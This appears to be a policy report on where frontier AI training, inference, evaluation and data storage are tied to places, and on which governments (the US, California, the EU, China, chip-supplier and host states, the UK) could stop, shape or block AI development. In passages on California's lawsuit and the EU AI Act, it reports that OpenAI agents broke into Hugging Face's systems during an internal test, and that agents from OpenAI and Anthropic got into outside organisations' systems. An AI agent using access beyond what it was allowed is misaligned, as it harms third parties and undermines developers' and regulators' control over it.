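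The people who remain may become harder to replace. AI takes over well-specified tasks first, and fewer people are good at the work that is left, which is deciding what to try and judging whether a surprising result is real. A government that wanted to keep these people would have fewer of them to monitor, and a company that wanted to leave would have fewer to relocate. Manus moved with just over 40 technical staff.

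If AI could also do the judging, research would become a kind of inference, and a developer could run it anywhere it had enough chips and trusted the site with the weights. Exit bans would then do little to keep research in a country. This would help countries with chips more than countries with researchers. China, which US export controls keep short of advanced chips, would lose some of the advantage it gets from training so many people.

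## The five stages compared

In this table, a "strong" tie holds a stage of the work in particular places, and a developer can mostly ignore a "weak" one.

| Stage | Latency | Data residency | Power | Talent | Chips | Time needed to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak towards users, because nobody is waiting. Strong between chips, unless the sites have good links | Weak: much of the data is public text | Strong: about 55 MW for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations | Medium: few people can design a run, but they can manage it remotely | Strong: tens of thousands must work together | A day for the files, a month or more to rent a cluster, 1 to 3.6 years to build a gigawatt campus |
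| Fine-tuning | Weak: nobody is waiting | Strong for private records | Weak: a small job needs one server at most | Weak: a cloud service does most of the work | Weak: 2 to 8 for a small job | Minutes to hours, if the data may leave |
| Inference | Weak for chat and agents, medium for voice, strong for driving | Strong for hospitals, banks and governments, weak for most other users | Medium: a lot in total, but easy to divide among sites | Weak: software routes the requests | Medium: any permitted site with spare chips will do | Under a second for a request, minutes to install the weights at a new site |
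| Data storage | Weak, though chips need a copy nearby | Strong: the law can limit both the country and the host | Weak: it uses almost no computing | Medium: engineers have to rebuild live systems | Weak: it needs hardly any | Hours to copy, but more than six years for France's health platform |
| Evaluation | Weak for tests, strong for contact with staff | Medium: developers keep logs and weights on their own machines, mainly for secrecy | Weak: several per cent of a project's computing | Strong: few people are qualified, and most live near San Francisco or London | Weak so far: two servers can run a large open model | Minutes for a remote test, months to place people inside a company |

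### Where the cases agree

Copying files is rarely what holds work in place. Weights take minutes to send, and most collections of data take hours.

Distance to users matters less than governments and builders tend to claim, though sources disagree about inference. Brookings calls inference latency-sensitive and says that sites near users perform better. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that distance hardly matters, because a model writing 100 words a second needs about 10 seconds for a 1,000-word answer, and even a data centre on the Moon would add only about 2 seconds. Epoch AI seems right about text, but its calculation uses the time for the whole answer, which is the wrong measure for a voice call.

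The large projects all needed power and chips, and the countries that had one often lacked the other. China has plenty of electricity, but its developers went to Malaysia for chips. The Gulf states have energy but need American licences for chips. Power also limits how much of the industry a country can host. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American power generation and 2.5% of China's, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Britain could easily host one large training run, but it couldn't host most of the world's training without a very different grid.

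### Where they pull apart

Training looks tied to a place in Indiana and movable in Malaysia, mainly because the runs differ in size. At the efficiency of the 55 MW run, the 200 MW that G42 has built in Abu Dhabi could do about 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Many sites could handle a smaller run. A run of 10^27 operations would take the Abu Dhabi site about nine months, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need one of a few American campuses or several linked sites.

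Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are on the portable side of that line, but the largest may not be. In a reply on backslashN's forum thread, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable and Mythos could have used more than 10^26 operations.

Linking sites makes a training run less tied to one place, but the developer has to choose a training method that works over long distances. One such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, also works across different kinds of hardware, so a developer could combine whatever clusters it can find, if the method also works for models much larger than the ones Google trained with it.

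Customers who used the same damaged buildings in the Gulf fared differently in the outage depending on whether their data could move. Amazon told customers to pick new regions that suited their latency and data residency needs, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. The National's *Live updates* (2026) reports that many were running elsewhere by 24 March, about three weeks after the first strikes. But TeleGeography writes that banks, hospitals and local government agencies under strict residency rules could not legally restore their services abroad and had to wait for service to return. It suggests that governments may eventually allow foreign backups. Until they do, residency laws that make data harder for foreign governments to reach also make it easier to lose in a war.

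Inference has the same legal tie, but providers have found it easier to accommodate. According to Ansari, customers can now keep inference inside a chosen jurisdiction because the main vendors already sell this. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends its single-region option for the strictest rules and wider routing for rules that cover a whole geography, such as the EU. A hospital can query a model from anywhere that has a permitted site, but moving its archive is much harder.

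Evaluation is the least settled of the five stages, because tests may soon need much more computing, which would tie them to places with chips. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and found that agents need more tokens to solve tasks that take people longer. An evaluator with a fixed budget runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first and may underrate the model. Two rented servers can run DeepSeek's public benchmarks, but they may not be enough for tasks that take a person several days.

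Outside evaluators already have strong reasons to work on the developer's premises. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as relying substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests. An outsider can't fully check the report without seeing that evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. These evaluators would come from the same small pool of experts.

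### Placing new work and moving what exists

Developers seldom move a data centre campus; they build the next one elsewhere, which is much easier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that pace is steady, total capacity also doubles about every nine months. A country that kept all its data centres but attracted no new ones would then have about half its former share of the world's computing after nine months, and a sixteenth after three years.

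New capacity has also become harder to place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers once rented small amounts of computing, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and now have to build data centres and expand chip factories. A developer choosing a site today is often choosing where it will train in two years. Providers can still route an inference request to a site within a second, but only among data centres planned long before.

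### A stop order at home

Suppose an American developer is 50 days into a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations when its government orders it to stop. The run uses about 39,000 H100s, and the model has a trillion weights. The developer wants to do the remaining 5 × 10^25 operations abroad. The chip estimate assumes 30% utilisation, and the true number could easily be half or twice that.

Whether the company can legally finish the run abroad depends on the wording of the order. If the order covers only machines in the United States, finishing abroad is legal unless the government takes further action. If it binds the company everywhere, managers who continue the run are breaking the law, and most of them live where American prosecutors can reach them. The rest of the example assumes that the government issues the narrower order and then tries to close the loophole.

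**In a week** the developer could move the files. A saved state of the run, which includes the weights and a record of earlier gradients, is perhaps 10 terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 2.2 hours to transfer, and the 80 terabytes of training data would take another 18. Both sizes are assumptions, but the transfer would finish in under five days even if the real sizes were five times larger. A few dozen engineers could fly out in the same week or manage the run from an office in London.

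The government has no general licence requirement for exporting model weights, so it would have to act quickly to stop this. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can use the Act to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including transfers of weights, without Congress's approval. If the government declared the threat and blocked the transfers on the same day, it could probably keep the files in the country. If it waited three days, the time between the filing of the November rule and its taking effect, the copies might already be abroad.

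The developer wouldn't have anywhere to use them yet, unless it already rented enough chips abroad. Developers with large foreign inference clusters could switch some of that capacity to training, leaving less for their customers.

**In three months** the developer could rent a cluster and, with luck, finish the run. The remaining work takes 50 days on 39,000 H100s, so training has to restart within 40 days of the order. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $185 million, which a frontier developer can afford. Moving into an existing site this fast has a precedent. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre within the month. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, over five times what this run needs.

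Colossus 1 is also in Tennessee, and the two companies wanted the deal. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the cluster's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training the Grok models, so Anthropic uses it for inference. A cluster abroad could have the same problem.

Whether any cluster is available depends on the month. In September 2026 *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of rentable chips had "gone to zero". By late November a sudden oversupply was pushing rents down, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. In early December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described developers subletting capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the top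 developers together hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, but most of the rest has other users.

Waiting for a new building wouldn't help. Epoch AI usually assumes 150 days between finishing a data centre's roof and running its first chips, so the roof would need to have been on for nearly four months when the order came. The chips could physically be shipped from home. At about 130 kg per eight-chip server, they weigh around 630 tonnes, which half a dozen large cargo planes could carry. But Redwood Research notes that taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if their owner doesn't sell them. The developer probably rents the chips anyway, and an owner like Amazon or Microsoft would refuse to ship them.

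At this stage, the government could probably stop the developer most easily by cutting off its money. Under IEEPA it could freeze the company's funds and forbid payments to the data centre's foreign landlord, and nearly every large international bank would comply to keep its American business. An American cloud company with data centres abroad would have to comply too, so the developer would need a foreign landlord and a way to pay it. That landlord would also worry about jeopardising its next order of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses chips already abroad, even if their current holder took no part in the original export. The rule applies to Chinese customers, but the government could write a similar one for a developer it wanted to stop.

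**In three years** the developer could build its own site. A 55 MW site would cost about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's rule of $38 billion per gigawatt. Time would not be the main obstacle, since gigawatt campuses have taken between one and 3.6 years to build and SpaceXAI reportedly built the original Colossus 1 in 122 days. The developer could also move much of its research staff abroad, if they wanted to go and another country gave them visas. Manus moved more than 40 engineers in about three months.

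The developer would still need chips. The United States claims control over chips made with American technology anywhere in the world, and Redwood Research argues that the US could press manufacturers to cut the developer off. Huawei would be the obvious alternative, but it can't yet make enough chips for China. By then the run itself would matter little. If capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the developer would need 16 times as much computing after three years to keep its present share of the world's total. That growth rate is an extrapolation, and a slump in AI spending could lower it a lot.

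Redwood Research concludes that a frontier company could not leave and stay competitive unless it was already extremely far ahead. It says a whole company would have to move millions of chips, but finishing one run needs far fewer. A developer that had copied its files in time and found a willing landlord could plausibly finish this model before falling behind. The weakest part of Redwood Research's case is its forecast that the government would use all these powers, even against a move to an allied country. No frontier developer has tried to leave, so the forecast is based on how Washington has treated chips, Huawei and Iran.

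## Which governments have leverage over frontier development

An American developer would lose more by leaving the United States than by leaving any other country, but that doesn't determine which governments can influence its everyday work. Some researchers think the countries that host the chips have this power. Others point to the countries where the cloud companies and chip designers have their headquarters. The European Union relies on the size of its market for influence.

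### Host, home state or market

Supporters of compute governance, which means regulating AI through its chips, point out that officials can find and inspect chips because they fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes control over one's own territory as the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction, and one that small states have too. A country hosting the chips could, for example, require developers to submit their algorithms and data for an audit before training starts, which would affect every country where the finished model was sold.

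To find out which states could do this, they listed the regions of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They noted which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region and interviewed ten experts. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered AI chips. The census sorted countries into three groups:

- **Compute North**: the United States, China and 15 others, with chips good enough for training
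- **Compute South**: 13 countries with only older chips, which are better suited to running models
- **Compute Desert**: everyone else, including most poor countries.

A pilot described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* put 13 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in the first group. The method counts regions rather than chips, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips.

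The map is now largely out of date. It put the UAE in the Compute Desert, and three years later a 200 MW site in Abu Dhabi is entering tests. It put Malaysia in the Compute South shortly before Alibaba and ByteDance began training their latest models in the region. It also put Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, in the Compute South.

The case for the home state rests on a different principle of international law, that a country can regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this reaches. In 2024 they put the same question about data centre projects to an AI search tool for each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. The 775 projects they found were in 123 countries and worth about $360 billion. The American share of that value, 48%, rose to 56% for AI projects, while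 companies from the host country operated only 11% of the total. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's computing capacity inside the United States, which gives an American reach of

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

The 76% figure uses money as a stand-in for computing. It would rise to 89% if American companies ran about 75% of the value with no known operator, the same share they run of the rest. Chinese projects are probably missing from the data, and including them would lower the figure. The figure also measures legal claims rather than control. Richardson and colleagues expect that the US government would have to negotiate with host countries before acting on many of these claims.

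Some people argue that the location of a developer's buildings and headquarters matters little if the developer needs customers elsewhere. Companies that sell to the EU's 450 million people have to follow EU rules, and making one product that meets them is often cheaper than making two. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

A country can host AI infrastructure without fully controlling it. At Stargate UAE, the land and electricity are Emirati, but the foreign partners include OpenAI and Oracle, and Nvidia designs the chips. The UAE could cut the power, but it couldn't replace the chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* warns that counting infrastructure by location can overstate a country's control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026)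 treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

### Stopping, shaping and blocking use

Development covers training, testing and research, while use covers selling a model or running it for customers. A government that bans a chatbot restricts its use but does not slow the training of the next model.

A government can stop a training run with one order that somebody will obey, but to shape how a developer trains and tests, it needs rules, inspectors who understand the work, and a developer that stays in its jurisdiction. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about frontier developers, most of which are American.

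| Government | Stop a training run | Shape development | Block use on its territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Strong abroad, legally uncertain at home | Weak so far | Medium |
| California | Weak | Medium | Medium |
| China | Strong for Chinese developers, very weak for others | Strong for Chinese developers | Strong |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | Weak at first, strong after a year or more | Weak | Medium |
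| EU | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| Gulf and South-East Asian hosts | Strong at one site, weak overall | Weak | Medium |
| UK | Weak | Medium, by consent | Medium |

### The US federal government

The US government can withhold chips, access to the banking system, visas and the services of the big American cloud companies. An American developer that left the country would need to replace all of these at once.

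The US government has used this power mainly against foreigners. Chinese developers got around its chip controls by training in Malaysia, until a November 2026 rule blocked most of this training.

American developers have faced much lighter demands. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. The White House said three months later that it had used the Act to compel reports, so developers seem to have complied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress hasn't passed a replacement.

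The federal response was mild even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Park reports on the news site Forkast that the White House sought voluntary cooperation on the same day that 15 states formally told OpenAI to preserve evidence.

The president's power to stop a training run inside the United States is uncertain. The emergency law that a president could use to freeze payments to a foreign landlord requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest, and a run in Indiana by an American company might involve neither. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not keep control of the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. A president who halted a domestic run without a new law could face a similar challenge, although a developer might prefer to comply rather than fight a government that issues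 visas to its workers and awards it contracts.

### California and the other states

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California is a home state too. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

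According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He says this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them.

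OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also pointed to steps it had taken since the attack, including independent reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

If Bonta wins, a judge could decide how OpenAI contains and tests its unreleased models, a power very few governments have now. The case could take a long time. Californian counties and cities sued lead paint makers on the same legal theory in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI would probably settle much faster, because it has more to lose from years of disclosure in court.

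The state had more leverage in 2025, when OpenAI could not restructure without its approval. Bonta cleared the plan after OpenAI signed a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model. The attack a year later suggests that the commitments either didn't cover internal testing well or didn't work.

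California also has laws that apply to every large developer. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By Kaplan's account, most Claude models released in 2026 would fall below 10^26 operations, so the threshold may now miss much of the frontier it seemed to describe when legislators wrote it.

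Some developers challenge regulation in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company argued that the law would destroy trade secrets.

Moving to Texas would not get OpenAI out of the current suit, because it has users in California and past conduct there. A move would reduce California's leverage over the company's future work, but it could also drive away researchers. If OpenAI lost 50 of them, each worth the $20 million or so that Meta paid per person for Manus, the loss would be about $1 billion.

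Other states have mostly gone after the product or asked for records:

- Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks.
- Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack.
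- Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the demands of the 15 states.

The coalition includes Texas, which hosts OpenAI's Abilene campus, and Indiana, which hosts Anthropic's largest campus. Neither state seems to have used its leverage over these sites, and both want the investment. Counties sometimes refuse a campus, but the developer usually builds it elsewhere and does the same work there.

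States could also lose some of this power to the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The California Attorney General lobbied against it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them. Its strictest duties generally start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models above that line have to assess and reduce dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

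The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models, order corrective measures, fine providers and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply until December 2027 or later.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic then received questions about the summer's incidents, in which agents from both companies got into outside organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information,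 including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The EU hasn't yet tested whether it can change how either company trains or contains its models.

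The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this covers the incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still show that the companies had failed to assess their risks properly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments about models that a developer uses only inside the company, and Ansari takes it to establish that the Act covers them with only narrow exceptions. The Commission's case is probably strongest where the developer was testing a model it already sold in Europe, and weakest for an experimental model it never meant to sell.

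The EU's leverage also depends on finding out about incidents. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion, while leaving the EU would give up $10 billion a year in revenue, so the developer would pay the fine and stay. But if obeying meant delaying a model worldwide for months, at a cost of $3 billion, the fine alone would not make it obey. The Commission would have to threaten to take the model off the European market.

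Some companies hold products back. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release an image-reading Llama model in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable, but it continued to develop the model for everyone else. Meta gave up little because the model was free to download. Holding back a product would be harder for a company that sells subscriptions. The EU can stop sales in Europe, but this gives it leverage over training in Indiana only if the developer wants to keep those sales.

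### China

Chinese developers can't easily ignore Beijing. They need approval to offer a chatbot to the public, their staff live in China, and officials can stop founders from travelling. The government also influences which chips they use. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips they could still import, to push them towards Chinese chips.

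China's leverage over American developers depends on how much business and infrastructure they have there. Meta, which earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers, unwound its purchase of Manus. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to China and have no campuses there, so they would lose almost nothing by ignoring an order from Beijing.

China could still reach foreign developers through their suppliers. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other products, then suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with Washington. The controls gave China leverage over the American government rather than over any particular developer. A long embargo would slow data centres everywhere and also hold back some of China's own suppliers.

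### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Nearly every frontier model depends on a few factories. According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024), Nvidia leads in designing AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates making them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced ones. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. New factories take years to build, so a developer could not replace any of these suppliers quickly.

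An embargo would have little effect at first, because existing chips would keep running. With capacity doubling every nine months, a year without new chips would leave developers with

2^(−12/9) ≈ 40%

of the computing they had expected to have by then. That would be a severe setback, but no training run already under way would stop.

These countries have used their power over chips, though usually at Washington's request. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and at the start of 2024 it revoked a licence for some older ones. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers after an American order. A month later the United States restricted exports of fast memory to China, including Korean products. Chinese chipmakers responded by getting more out of older machines and stockpiling.

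None of the three has tried this on an American developer. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, American companies are TSMC's largest customers, and ASML's best machines contain American parts that give Washington a legal claim over them. Taiwan acted on its own in September 2025, when it announced curbs on chip sales to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute, but it suspended them within days.

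A supplier state would also struggle to target one company. TSMC sells chips to Nvidia, server makers build them into machines, and a cloud company rents these to the developer. To influence how OpenAI trains its models, Taiwan would have to attach conditions that followed each chip through those sales, as the United States tries to do with its rule on Chinese customers. A general embargo would be much simpler, but it would hurt every other customer and Taiwan's own economy.

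### Host states in the Gulf and South-East Asia

A host government can withhold land, electricity and permits. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 until January 2022 because they used so much power. The pause let Singapore control demand on its grid, but many companies built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, where it had no authority over them.

Malaysia now has data centers but has used its leverage mainly to carry out another government's policy, as when it told operators to stop serving Megaspeed. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar trouble for 30% of Malaysian projects, compared with 12% in the whole dataset. The most common causes across the dataset were local politics or regulation and shortages of money, power, staff or chips. Developers know about these problems, which weakens a host's bargaining position.

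The Gulf states have more to offer because they can supply both energy and investment. The dependence that Brookings fears is still hypothetical, though, and no Gulf government is known to have made demands about how a developer trains. The region's share of AI computing is also small. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) projects that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will hold over 90% of the leading companies' AI computing.

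A host government that wanted to shape training would first need to know what its data centres are doing. Norway has made a modest start by requiring operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. The compute-governance proposal goes much further, with audits of algorithms and data before a training run. If only one small host adopted it, developers would train elsewhere, but if most large hosts did, accepting the audit would be the cheapest option. Most of the computing is in the United States, however, so the plan also depends on the developers' home state.

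### The United Kingdom

Britain can offer expert testers and a market of nearly 70 million people, about a sixth the size of the EU's. No British law lets ministers stop a training run, and Ansari lists the country's code of practice for frontier AI as "emerging, non-statutory".

Leaving Britain would be expensive for Google, because DeepMind is based there, and much less so for OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers cooperate voluntarily with the UK AI Security Institute, which requires little of them, and they might stop if the government asked for a burdensome change.

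Britain has firmer powers over use. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature within days. Other governments were threatening action at the same time, so Ofcom was not solely responsible. The change affected what Grok would do for users but not how xAI trained it.

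If Parliament made testing a condition of selling in Britain, developers would probably accept it, particularly if the tests matched European ones. Threatening to block sales would be much less effective at getting developers to stop training.

### Proposals for a power to block training

Most proposals would regulate release or punish violations afterwards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Over the last 50 days of a 10^26-operation run, one violation would cost

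50 × $250,000 = $12.5 million

or about 7% of the $185 million that it would cost to rent chips for the same period. A developer in a race might treat that as a fee. A fine can support an order to stop, but at this level it couldn't replace one.

An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced models that hadn't gone through a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government real power over use but wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model and running it internally.

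California came closest to regulating the start of training. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to have safety plans before training began. The attorney general could have sued to enforce it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it would regulate models by their size rather than by the risks of their use.

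The argument for acting before or during training has become stronger since then. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a rule about release would not have prevented it. It is also much easier to copy finished weights than to move a training run.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably say beforehand which run will produce something dangerous. A government could use the amount of computing as a guide, but it is becoming less reliable. Ansari writes that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model tries each problem many times. Four known techniques, including adapting a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones, let a developer get a very capable model while staying below a threshold. A better rule might allow runs to start but require tests at set points, with power to halt the run if the model fails. That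 would need inspectors inside the company, and few people could do the job.

A government that can block a developer's training could also abuse that power by favouring a competitor or demanding changes that have nothing to do with safety. Requiring it to convince a court within days would limit such abuse, but would cause some delay in a real emergency.

A government could most simply enforce a block through the companies that own the chips. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent chips, so an order to a few cloud companies could stop a training run even if the developer refused to obey. If the estimate by Richardson and colleagues is roughly right, the American government could in principle reach most of the world's computing capacity this way. A government would have to give a direct order to Google and other developers that own their chips.

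Other countries are trying to gain more leverage without such a power. Uuk reports on an open letter that urges EU leaders to use the AI Act's full range of penalties, up to removing models from the market, and build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing and test results. The letter also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. The European Commission is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the American midterm election results will help.

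An agreement would matter most if it included the United States and the countries that make the chips, because a developer that left those countries would have very few places to continue its work. An agreement that included the EU and Britain but not the United States would mainly affect what developers could sell.
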